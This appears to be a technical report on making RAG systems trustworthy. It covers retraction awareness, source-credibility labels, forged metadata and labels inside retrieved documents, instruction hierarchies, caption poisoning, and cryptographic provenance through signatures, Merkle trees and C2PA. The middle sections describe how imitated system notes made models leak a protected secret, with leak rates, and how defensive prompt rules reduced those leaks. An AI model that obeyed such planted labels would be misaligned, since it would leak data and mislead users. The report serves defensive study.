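A model's memory is a poor substitute for up-to-date retraction data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models would presumably recognise a smaller share of less famous retractions. Across the three models, there were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 valid papers.

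Metze and colleagues found far more false alarms than Thelwall did when they gave 21 chatbots a list of references, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. References normally name the authors, whereas Thelwall's prompts gave only titles and abstracts. The list had 132 papers, including 100 by Joachim Boldt, who has a long record of retractions. Journals had retracted half of those 100. The chatbots wrongly called almost 18% of his valid papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of valid papers by other people named J. Boldt. They may have treated his name as a label for all his work, but the two studies also used different models and prompts, which could account for some of the difference between their results.

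Newer chatbots still make this mistake at least occasionally. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* that they had asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in April 2017, without mentioning the retraction. One answer can't establish an error rate, but the retraction was more than nine years old, so a recent training cutoff can't explain the omission.

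### What media background added in CONFACT

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFACT, a dataset for testing whether information about publishers helps models settle contradictions. The researchers turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

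Three small models from 2024 answered the questions with and without background from Media Bias/Fact Check. In a hybrid version, a language model used web searches to write descriptions of publishers missing from the list. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over "yes" and "no", for direct answers on the 287 confirmed conflicts.

| Use of the background | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
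| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove low-rated sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Put the description beside each passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| The same, with the hybrid descriptions | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 |

Placing descriptions beside the passages raised all three models' scores by 0.3 to 4.3 points. Adding credibility to the ranking lowered all three, perhaps because the most credible publisher often didn't have the most relevant page. Ge and colleagues describe a 10-point F1 gain for Llama on the full set of 611 claims, but their results for direct answers show a 3.2-point rise, from 66.1 to 69.3. Accuracy is less informative here because the right answer is "no" for 82% of the confirmed conflicts, so always answering "no" would give higher accuracy than any in the table.

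The study acknowledges that its method treats a publisher's credibility as fixed over time. It also used labels from 2018 to train the model that turns descriptions into scores, then applied that model to pages collected in September 2024. It did not measure how this gap affected the results.

An outdated description of a source could mislead a model the way a mistaken one did when Llama was asked whether the deficit had come down under Britain's Conservatives. Llama had correct evidence from the fact-checkers at Full Fact and contrary evidence from Tax Research UK. A generated description wrongly called Tax Research UK highly reliable, which led Llama to the wrong answer. The model would receive an outdated description in the same form.

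The effect of an outdated entry would depend on how the system uses it. A filter would keep a source that has declined or delete one that has improved. In the ranking formula, relevance + 0.8 × credibility, an outdated credibility of 0.9 would raise a passage's score by 0.56 if the correct value were now 0.2. In a written description beside the Einstein story, the model might read that the magazine had decades of careful reporting behind it. Unlike a score, a description can include the date of the assessment and the owner's name at the time, which would give the model some reason to doubt it.

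Researchers could test this by running CONFACT once with descriptions from 2019 and once with descriptions from 2024, then comparing the answers for publishers whose rating changed. Comparing all the answers would mostly hide the effect, because most ratings probably stayed the same.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Operators can put expiry dates on ratings, subscribe to retraction data, check who owns a site, or rate each article separately. Each remedy covers only some of the failures:

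| Remedy | Expired domain | Hijacked journal | Retracted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Helps once the rating expires | No help if the real journal's rating is current | No help |
| Retraction data | No help | No help | Helps if the paper is listed and matched |
| Ownership check | Helps if the change is visible | Helps if it compares the site with the journal's real address | No help |
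| Rating per article | Helps if the scorer spots the falsehood | Same | Helps if the scorer sees the retraction notice |

**Expiry dates** cost reviewers' time. Suppose 2% of well-rated sources go bad each year, at random times, and reviewers recheck each one every T years. On average, the share with an outdated rating is

1 − (1 − e^(−0.02T)) / (0.02T)

For a list of 10,000 sources, this gives:

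| Time between reviews | Reviews per year | Outdated ratings on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,333 | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 3 months | 40,000 | 0.25% |

The 2% is only an illustration. The average also understates the danger from a forger, who can buy an address just after a review and use its rating for almost the whole period. Letting ratings expire also harms honest sources if reviewers fall behind. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, an established newspaper whose rating lapsed to "unknown" would drop from 0.75 to 0.35, which is lower than a blog's weight.

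**Retraction data** is the cheapest remedy for scientific papers. Tay points out that Retraction Watch's database is free to download, and Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, puts it at well over 50,000 entries. The operator's main cost is matching those entries to every copy in the index, including preprints and uploaded PDFs. Facts that software has already extracted from a retracted paper need removing too, as do stored answers based on them. The list itself will have gaps, because people compile it by hand, and Retraction Watch's cofounder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that nobody has the resources for a comprehensive one. (Systems with digital signatures have a similar problem when they revoke a stolen key.)

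An operator must also decide what to do with a match. Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default, with an option to show them clearly marked. Labenbacher and colleagues prefer a warning in general-purpose chatbots, since a user may be asking about the history of a retracted claim. A warning is safer if ordinary software, rather than the model, adds it to the citation, because models often left it out in the tests above. Chauhan proposes that evaluations of AI research systems penalise unmarked citations of retracted work, which would give developers a reason to prevent them.

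**Ownership checks** can automatically compare a site's registration record, hosting and stated publisher with those on file when it received its rating. Honest publishers also change hosts and sell their sites, so some alerts will be false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. Private registration can hide the new owner, and a buyer who acquires an address before its registration is deleted may keep the original creation date. For journals, the operator needs a trusted list of real addresses, which someone has to maintain.

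**Ratings per article** keep an article from inheriting its source's reputation, but they take far more work. At one minute per article, human reviewers would need 60,000 hours for the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles from 2024, so a credibility scorer would have to do the rating, with the weaknesses described earlier. Scientific papers are no easier to rate. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, GPT OSS 120B reported errors in 58% to 95% of papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 in at least 97%. A scorer that flags nearly every paper can't identify the ones that deserve retraction.

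It makes sense for most operators to add retraction data first, then run ownership checks on every rated site and send the alerts to human reviewers. The system would suspend a site's rating as soon as its owner changed, so routine reviews could be less frequent. Article-level scoring is more practical if the system reserves it for sites with suspended ratings.

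## Keeping system labels separate from claims inside the text

A document's writer can type the same plain words that CAG uses as labels, and the prompts of Pan and colleagues have no closing mark to show where a passage ends. If the Einstein story has a genuine "low" label but contains the phrase for a high one halfway through, the model receives what looks like two passages, one labeled low and one labeled high. A writer can imitate dates in the same way, because they also appear in the prompt as plain words. Pan and colleagues describe no test of such a passage.

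Operators can separate labels from text at several points, from when a document enters the collection to the calculations inside the model. Some methods keep labels and text strictly apart in the software, but the model may still treat them alike.

### One sequence of tokens

The software that builds a prompt can distinguish the system's words from a document's, but the model receives them all as a single sequence of tokens. Chat models also receive tags that mark system instructions, user messages and tool output, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that style can outweigh these tags. The study trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct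 tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under user tags. The classifiers measured whom the model treats as the speaker, not how credible it finds the text, but a credibility label typed into a document probably exploits the same confusion.

Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, a separate study from the deep research tests by Zhu and colleagues, tested imitated metadata in RAG. A retrieved document contained an invented secret, similar to a password. The system's instructions forbade revealing it, and the user asked for the exact line that contained it. Zhu then added text to the document that looked like the system's own notes on its status or on what the model could quote, without giving any command. The effect of this text is

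Effect = U(S, D + d) − U(S, D)

where S is the system's text, D the document, d the imitated metadata and U the share of answers that reveal the secret. Most conditions had 200 answers. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the imitations raised the share from zero to 20.5% on average.

The wording of the imitation label affected how often Qwen3.5-397B revealed the secret. It did so in 68.0% of answers without any added label, 69.0% with a nonsense label and 91.5% with one that appeared to permit disclosure. These percentages measure leaked secrets, not false beliefs, so they can't predict how often a forged credibility label would work and are less useful than the comparison between defences.

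### Removing label-like text

The simplest defence is to filter each document as it enters the collection. The filter searches for the exact wording of each system label and either deletes it or inserts a character that breaks it up. Deleting one copy can join the text on either side into another, so the filter has to repeat the search until it finds none. After that, no passage can contain the exact wording of a system label.

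The filter does not remove labels that are worded differently or written in other languages. A broader filter would damage legitimate documents, such as medical reviews that grade the certainty of their evidence as high or low. In Zhu's tests, stripping labels helped some models more than others.

Software that detects embedded commands is a poor substitute for keeping system labels separate from the text. Zhu tried two language models as detectors. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the passages with commands but only 2.0% of those with imitated metadata. The Gemini detector flagged 100% of the passages with commands and 68.2% of those with imitated metadata.

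When the software replaced the secret itself with a placeholder after retrieval, disclosure fell to zero in both models that Zhu tested. This worked because the software knew which string to hide, but an operator who wants to remove false claims does not have a list of them.

### Delimiters and structured fields

A structured format such as JSON can hold the label and the passage in separate fields. It escapes quotation marks inside the passage, so a program that parses the format correctly cannot mistake one field for the other. Escaping doesn't protect a language model in the same way, because the model predicts text from all the tokens, including any label-like words inside the passage.

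An operator can also attach a random code to genuine labels and tell the model to ignore labels without it. If the code has eight hexadecimal characters and changes with each question, someone forging a label would have to guess the right one of about 4.3 billion values in advance. This makes an exact forgery nearly impossible, but the model might still treat a label without the code as genuine.

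Zhu compared several layouts on DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the document contained imitated metadata, the model revealed the secret in 20.67% of answers under the original layout and 13.17% with a general warning. The rate fell to 4.00% when the document was marked as untrusted, to 0.17% when the prompt explicitly stated that labels inside documents could not change the system's rules, and to zero when the layout had separate parts for instructions and data. A general warning can also make results worse. In another test, it raised Qwen's average from 85.4% to 93.5%.

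The explicit rule did not work equally well in every model. In the retrieval test with the strongest effect, Zhu found the following shares of answers that revealed the secret:

| Model | No imitation | Most effective imitation | Imitation with the explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
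| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

In Qwen, the rule reduced disclosure to far below the level seen without a forged label. It must therefore have done more than cancel the forged label, perhaps by reminding the model of the ban on revealing secrets. A rule about credibility labels would not have this extra effect.

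The results also varied between runs. In one test with a standard retrieval framework, Gemini never revealed the secret when the document contained an imitation of an official note. In a rerun, it revealed the secret in 29.0% of answers. With 200 answers in each run, the difference is too large to be chance, and Zhu does not explain it. A zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

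### Training models to rank their inputs

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which some inputs outrank others. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks system instructions first, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with data and tool outputs at the bottom, which gives the model ten pairs of levels to learn. The model should follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-level one if they conflict.

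That rule protects credibility labels only if the system's instructions mention them. Unless the developer has written that ratings come only from a particular field, a sentence in the Einstein story claiming a high rating doesn't conflict with any instruction. The training also has to cover text that misstates its own rank. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for instruction hierarchies, includes an example written to look like a system instruction with a high priority number.

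Early results were poor. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models conflicting instructions about format, such as a system message that asked for at least ten sentences and a user message that asked for fewer than five. The models followed such an instruction 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When the instructions conflicted, they obeyed only the higher-ranked one in 9.6% to 45.8% of answers on average.

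Models trained on a hierarchy may learn to react to wording instead of rank. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of this type and then added a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. The model should have rejected that sentence from a user and accepted it from the system. It refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system, so it was apparently reacting to the wording. A model trained this way on credibility labels might learn to distrust genuine ones too.

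Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had learned another shortcut, treating the text closest to the start of the prompt as privileged. In one test, placing general sentences before the main instruction reduced its success rate from 100% to below 50%. More varied training examples helped, but the researchers expect models to learn new shortcuts.

Some newer models are better at separating the system's text from the document. Zhu placed the same statement of authority in different parts of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low revealed the secret in 87% of answers when the statement was in the system's text and in none when it was in the document. But DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed it more often when the statement was in the document (25%) than when it was in the system's text (15%).

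### Obeying a command and believing a claim

A passage can mislead a model by commanding it to answer "Einstein" or by claiming that the Nobel Committee has confirmed the story. A model that never obeys commands in documents is protected from the command but can still believe the claim. Instruction hierarchies do not determine how much a model should believe, because retrieval is useful only if the model accepts some of what it reads. Ye and colleagues describe tool output as content that a model should incorporate but never obey, so a false claim can still mislead a model that follows this rule.

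Models can respond quite differently to a description of credentials than to a statement of whose judgment takes precedence. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), pairs of models worked together, and the experimenters gave one of them higher status. When the experimenters described that model's credentials and expertise, the asymmetry between the partners was 6%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). When they stated whose judgment took precedence, which was essentially an instruction, the asymmetry was 35% (p < 0.001). The figures come from a pilot and a later experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

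A label in a passage may act as evidence that the text is reliable. If the system has also told the model to give more weight to highly rated passages, the label triggers that instruction too, so a forger can exploit it without writing a command. Telling the model to "use the ratings" without specifying where genuine ratings appear allows this.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) measures persuasion by authority and harmful compliance separately. Instructions to suppress them changed each by no more than 1 or 2% in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models from 2024.

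Tests of RAG defences should also separate obeying a command from believing a claim. Researchers could add a command to the Einstein passage in one condition, a claim that the passage has been verified in another, and neither in a third, then count how often the model answers "Einstein". If a defence lowers the count for the command but not for the claim, it has reduced obedience without changing belief. Zhu's experiment doesn't test this difference, because the system had forbidden the model to reveal the secret, whereas repeating a retrieved claim is normally what the model is supposed to do.

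### Marking tokens inside the model

A writer can type any word but cannot set the numbers that the software attaches to each token. Wang and colleagues used one of these numbers, the position ID, which gives a token's place in the sequence. If the system's text ends at position 8, the user's text normally continues at 9, 10 and 11. Their method adds a gap d, so the user's text starts at d + 9 and continues at d + 10 and d + 11. The order within each part stays the same, and the jump marks where the user's text begins. They report that fine-tuning with this gap improved role separation and reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

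*ASIDE* (2025) changes the embedding that represents each token. The word "high" gets one embedding in an instruction and a different one in data. Developers can add the method to an existing model because it changes only the step that looks up embeddings.

With both methods, no one can forge the mark by writing text, provided that the pipeline assigns every token to the right part. The model still has to be trained to use the mark. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API usually lack.

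Two categories may be too few for credibility labels. If "instruction" covers the system's prompt and "data" covers everything retrieved, a genuine label and its passage could both count as data. To separate them, a developer would need a third category for the pipeline's own labels and training examples in which a passage imitates one, which neither method was designed for.

### Labels that never enter the prompt

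The pipeline can use its labels to rank, remove or weigh passages without showing the labels to the model. CrAM changes the model's attention, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon reorder search results. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) proposes a system that keeps trust scores outside the documents and records fingerprints of both, so that anyone can recalculate a ranking and detect a changed score.

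With this design, adding "High credibility of text:" to a passage cannot change its score unless a credibility scorer processes the phrase and raises the score because of it. But the phrase still reaches the model, without the genuine "low" label that might have contradicted it, so the operator should filter label-like text even when the prompt contains no labels.

Models without special training may lose little accuracy when the labels are hidden. Pan and colleagues tested six such models on seven question sets, once with passages reordered by relevance and once with labels in the prompt. Reordering gave the better score in 29 of the 42 comparisons. ChatGPT was the exception, scoring better with labels on five of the seven sets. All of these models are old. The test also reordered passages by relevance, so it doesn't show how well reordering by source reliability would work.

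### The same claim in a tool result and in plain text

Many systems deliver retrieved passages as a tool result, a message that returns the output of a search or another program. If models gave these messages extra weight, a false claim could gain authority simply by being stored in a database. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 for this effect in August 2026.

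The model had to choose one of three colour codes for an invented item or abstain. The conversation supplied one of the codes without evidence. The table counts only the trials in which that code was wrong.

| Part | Where the wrong code appeared | Times the model adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
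| 1 | Tool result with extra fields, one reading "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text in the same message | 60 of 60 |

The first part had 144 conversations, including 48 in which the supplied code was correct. The second part had 48 and found the largest difference again, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0047). Based on these data alone, tool results seem far more persuasive than text.

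But the assistant's earlier statement was a weak comparison, because the model ignored it even in the 12 trials where the statement gave the correct code. For the third part, with 120 conversations, Bronder announced two records in advance, told the model to inspect both, and placed both in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model now adopted the wrong code at least as often from plain text as from a tool result. Since it adopted the code from plain text every time, tool results could not have done better, so the test doesn't prove that the two have equal weight.

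The "unchecked" field did not reduce adoption of wrong codes. It may have made the model less likely to use correct ones, since correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 when the supplied code was right. However, the wrapper added ten fields and changed their order, so the drop can't be attributed to the word "unchecked". Run-to-run variation also matters with samples this small. Adoption from the same kind of tool result fell from 14 of 24 to 7 of 24 in four days, for reasons Bronder could not identify.

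Bronder tested one model on one artificial task, and the raw data are not public. The model also had no reason to think the code was wrong, so adopting it may have been a sensible way to complete the task. In the Nobel case, the model knows something about the subject and has four passages that disagree. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that always returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code.

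### Who sets each metadata field

Keeping system labels separate from the text protects them only if the information in the system's channel is accurate. An attacker who can write to that channel gains more when the model is better at distinguishing it from the text, as Gemini's 87% result suggests.

Attackers can poison metadata, so a field should not count as trusted just because it is metadata. To plant poisoned captions, Edemacu and Shokri had a language model write false ones, discarded those that matched the picture too poorly, and kept the one closest to the question.

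The 91% success rate mentioned earlier came from SigLIP, a retriever that found the right picture for only 15.2% of the questions without an attack. On the same questions, success rates were 37% to 53% with the other three retrievers. The measure may also overstate success, because it counts any answer that appears in the planted caption. On a second question set, SigLIP retrieved the planted caption for 11.4% of questions, but about 25% of the attacks counted as successful. The loss of accuracy is more reliable evidence. With the retriever CLIP and the answering model LLaVA, accuracy on the second set fell from 38.3% to 7.9%.

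Rewording the questions barely helped. Checking whether each caption matched its picture didn't help either, because the false captions had been chosen to pass such a check and scored about the same as genuine ones.

Metadata can be unreliable even when the pipeline writes it and no attacker is involved. In *Faithful or Findable?*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) compared six ways of using a language model to describe datasets. Free rewriting improved search the most but was the least faithful to the data, because the model added unsupported details. An operator who chose a method by search performance alone would therefore pick the least faithful one.

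A safer design records who set each field and computes credibility labels only from what the pipeline has observed or looked up itself:

| Field | What the publisher or uploader controls | What the pipeline can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Any address named in the text or a tag | The address from which the crawler downloaded the page |
| Date | The stated publication date | When the crawler first saw this text |
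| Publisher or journal | The name on the page | Whether the download address matches the operator's list for that name |
| Author | The byline | Very little without an outside record |
| Source type | A tag such as "news" or "research" | The type on the operator's own list for that address |
| Caption or summary | The wording | Whether it has changed since the last download |

The crawler's own date can repair part of CAG's formula. Suppose an Einstein story claims to date from 5 October 2026, but the crawler stored the same text in March 2019. For a question asked on 7 October 2026, the stated date gives an age of two days and leaves a relevance grade of 3 unchanged. The stored copy gives an age of seven and a half years, which lowers the grade to 1 even with the longest threshold of six months. The pipeline could calculate the age as

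T = question date − min(stated date, date first seen)

A publisher can then make a text look older but never newer than the pipeline's first copy. The age also can't be negative, which removes the earlier problem with future dates. However, a forger can rewrite an old story until the software no longer recognises it, and a genuinely new story gets no penalty. The rule would also penalise an honest page whose publisher rechecked it and updated only the date.

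Observed fields support only narrow conclusions. A download record shows that certain text came from a certain address at a certain time, but the address may have a new owner or the site may let anyone post there. An uploaded PDF may have no address at all. If a file names a journal as its publisher, the pipeline has to treat the name as a claim until it finds the article in the journal's own records or verifies a digital signature.

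## Signed documents and proof of origin

A pipeline can confirm that an uploaded PDF comes from the journal it names if the journal has signed the file. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the exact text, and anyone can check the signature without that key. The signature gives the document provenance, a verifiable record of who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Ordinary metadata can't prove either. But a signature usually covers a whole document, while the model receives only a few passages. Signed text also still seems to be rare.

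### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the texts are almost certainly identical.

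A hash alone does not show who computed it. An intruder who rewrites an article can compute a new hash and put it in place of the old one. A publisher prevents this with a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares:

σ = Sign(private key, H(document))

Verify(public key, H(document), σ) = true or false

Here H is the hash function and σ is the signature. Someone without the private key has no practical way to produce a valid signature for a new text.

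Readers must also know whose public key they have. A forger can create a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the Nobel Foundation. To guard against this, an organisation called a certificate authority checks identities and signs certificates, small files that each link a name to a public key. The reader's software has a list of authorities it accepts. *AuthSig* (2025) notes that DocuSign and Adobe Sign use such certificates for electronic documents.

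### One article from publisher to answer

For example, a science magazine might publish a biography of Röntgen that a RAG system later uses to answer the Nobel question. When the editors finish the article, the magazine's software hashes the text, signs the hash and attaches the signature and certificate. It also has a time-stamping service sign the hash together with the current time, which proves that the article existed by then.

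The crawler downloads the article and computes the hash itself. It checks that the signature matches, that the certificate comes from an accepted authority, and that the authority has not revoked it. It then compares the name in the certificate with the operator's list of publishers.

The index should store the signature and the certificate's serial number along with the result of the signature check. If it stored only a field reading "verified: yes", an intruder with write access could add the same field to the Einstein story. Storing the signature lets other software repeat the check just before it builds the prompt. This would catch changes made in a compromised cache, like those in Fasolino's tests, as long as nobody can alter the text after the check.

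Software should also write the citation, including the publisher's name and the date of the signature check, because a language model can't verify a signature by reading it and might repeat a false claim that a document is signed.

The signature confirms that the article comes from the magazine. The operator then looks up the magazine's rating and uses it to set the credibility label. If that rating is wrong or outdated, the system attaches a wrong label even though the source was verified correctly.

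### Proving that a passage belongs to a document

When a magazine signs a biography, the signature covers the whole article, but the prompt may contain only an eighth of it. The passage has a different hash from the article, so software can't check the signature from the passage alone. An operator that has kept the article can hash it again to check the signature, then confirm that the passage appears in it. This works well within one company, but not when a search provider sends a chatbot passages without the full documents.

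A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes of all the passages into one root hash, which the publisher signs. With it, a verifier can check one item without reading the rest, as *VCT* (2026) explains. For eight passages with hashes h1 to h8, the magazine's software computes:

h12 = H(h1 ∥ h2), h34 = H(h3 ∥ h4), h56 = H(h5 ∥ h6), h78 = H(h7 ∥ h8)

h1234 = H(h12 ∥ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ∥ h78)

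root = H(h1234 ∥ h5678)

The symbol ∥ means that the software joins two hashes before hashing them again. Suppose the third passage states that Röntgen won the 1901 prize. Its proof consists of three sibling hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Hash the passage to get h3.
2. Join h3 with h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 with h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 with h5678 and hash them to get the root.

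If the result equals the signed root, the passage belongs to the article. If an intruder changes "Röntgen" to "Einstein", h3 changes, and so does every hash computed from it. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (2025) describes the same kind of proof, made up of the item and the sibling hashes along its path.

The number of sibling hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of passages, rounded up. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so proofs stay small:

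| Passages in the document | Sibling hashes | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 64 | 6 | 192 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |

An embedding of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4,096 bytes, so a 96-byte proof adds about 2%. The signature and certificate take more space, but the index has to store them only once per document.

*MerkleSpeech* (2026) applies this method to speech recordings. It divides a recording into chunks, signs one root, and includes the recording's identifier and the chunk's number in each hash, so a chunk can't pass as part of another recording. A text system could include the document's identifier and the passage's number in the same way.

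The publisher has to choose where each piece ends before it knows how RAG systems will cut the article. One operator may use 200-word passages, while another may use overlapping 500-word passages. If the publisher hashes each paragraph separately, any operator that keeps paragraphs whole can verify them. Otherwise, the crawler can check the whole article, cut it as it likes, build a new hash tree and sign the root with the operator's key. Anyone who steals that key could then certify false passages.

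A Merkle proof also doesn't show whether a passage represents its document fairly. Suppose a signed article about hoaxes reports in its fifth passage that newly found papers name Einstein as the first winner, and explains in its sixth that the papers are fake. The fifth passage would verify, but on its own it would support the wrong answer. Sending the neighbouring passage too would reduce this risk and shorten the proof, because the pair needs only h78 and h1234.

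### When the text changes

Changes that a reader would not notice can break the match. A computer can store the "ö" in Röntgen as one character or as an "o" followed by a separate mark. Both look the same on screen but give different hashes. Software can avoid this by converting text to one standard form before hashing it, as the library *c2pa_unstructured_text* does for plain text. The conversion doesn't help if someone changes the spelling to "Roentgen" or replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones.

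Crawlers also usually strip menus, advertisements and formatting from a web page. They should therefore check the signature on the original file before stripping anything, and record which passages they took from it.

For sound, *MerkleSpeech* replaces the exact hash of a file with less fragile fingerprints of how each chunk sounds. A similar fingerprint for text would be risky because one loose enough to match harmless rewording might also match a false version, such as "Einstein won the first prize" in place of "Röntgen won the first prize".

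A translation or summary is a new text that the publisher never signed. The system can keep the signed original and cite it, or the translator can sign the translation together with the original's hash. That signature proves who translated which article, but not that the translation is accurate. The publisher also never signed the fact triples that *ReliableRAG* extracts, so the system would need to link each triple to a signed sentence.

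### How C2PA handles text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and Amazon, according to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. Each record, or manifest, contains statements about how the file was made or edited, a hash that ties those statements to the file, and a signature. C2PA (2025) says it prefers existing technology, such as the X.509 certificates that secure websites use, to make adoption easier.

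C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3 of its specification, from December 2025 (C2PA, 2026). Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers three methods in version 2.4. Encypher sells related signing services, so it has an interest in their adoption.

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | What could go wrong in a RAG pipeline |
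|---|---|---|
| Web page | In the page's header, or in a separate file that the header links to | The crawler keeps only the visible text |
| Source code, Markdown or XML | In a comment or a block at the start or end | The software removes comments |
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | Passages cut from earlier in the text don't contain it |

C2PA's implementation guidance also allows manifests to be stored in a separate repository, where they would survive text extraction as long as the pipeline keeps the link to them.

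The invisible characters cause the most trouble. The method turns each byte of the manifest into one invisible character, so a 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 characters to the text. Any that reach the model would waste space in its input. A filter that removes invisible characters to block hidden instructions could also delete the manifest before the crawler has checked it. The crawler should therefore check the manifest, remove it, and then split the text into passages.

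In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee responsible for the Unicode text standard that this method breaks the standard's rules for such characters. They concede that its placement is unlikely to disrupt search or text display. The C2PA specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*.

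C2PA uses Merkle trees for video, which lets software check parts of a file separately. For text, it hashes the whole document except the manifest, so a RAG operator who wants proofs for single passages must build their own Merkle tree.

### Linking a key to a publisher

A valid C2PA signature may identify a camera or an editing program instead of a publisher. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA moved away from identifying people and organisations and introduced a default list of trusted certificates for hardware and software. Operators who want to know the publisher can add other lists.

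The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, maintains such a list. According to the IPTC's *Media Provenance*, a publisher applies and proves its identity, and a certificate authority then issues the certificate. The IPTC makes no claim about whether the publisher's content is true.

Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a person or organisation in a World Wide Web Consortium format, could give more detail. For example, a registry could issue a credential stating which website belongs to a journal's registration number. This would help against hijacked journals if the journal signed its papers with the key named in the credential. C2PA removed its section on verifiable credentials in version 2.0, and a presentation by C2PA (2024) lists identity among the subjects of a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

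A certificate authority can mistakenly issue a forger a certificate in a famous publisher's name, and the real publisher may never find out. Transparency logs address this by recording signatures or certificates in a public list that allows additions but no deletions. A publisher can detect a fraud by monitoring the log for its own name, but only after the fraud has happened and only if someone does the monitoring.

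Sigstore, a signing service for software, combines a log with short-lived certificates tied to an organisation's login. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes how a client checks the certificate's dates and issuer, compares the name on it with the expected publisher's, verifies the signature, and obtains proof that the log contains the entry. A RAG crawler could run the same checks on documents.

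### Proposals for RAG and current adoption

Liu and colleagues' TrustRAG system checks documents before ranking them. It keeps records on several blockchains, which are shared ledgers that are hard to alter. The system hashes the retrieved documents, checks them against those records, and compares a combined hash with one it stored earlier. If any check fails, it stops. Otherwise, it returns the answer with proofs that a client can check.

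If a system stops whenever a document has been altered, an intruder can block the answer by altering just one. But dropping only the altered passages could be worse. If the intruder changed one letter in each of the four Röntgen passages, all four would fail the signature check and only the Einstein story would remain. The system should instead fetch clean copies or tell the user that evidence is missing.

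*VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the stored embeddings, which are lists of numbers, as well as the documents. Checking the signatures would reveal an altered embedding. Without that check, an intruder might alter one to make a false passage match more questions. The paper also defines one exact byte format for embeddings, because two programs that stored the same numbers differently would get different hashes.

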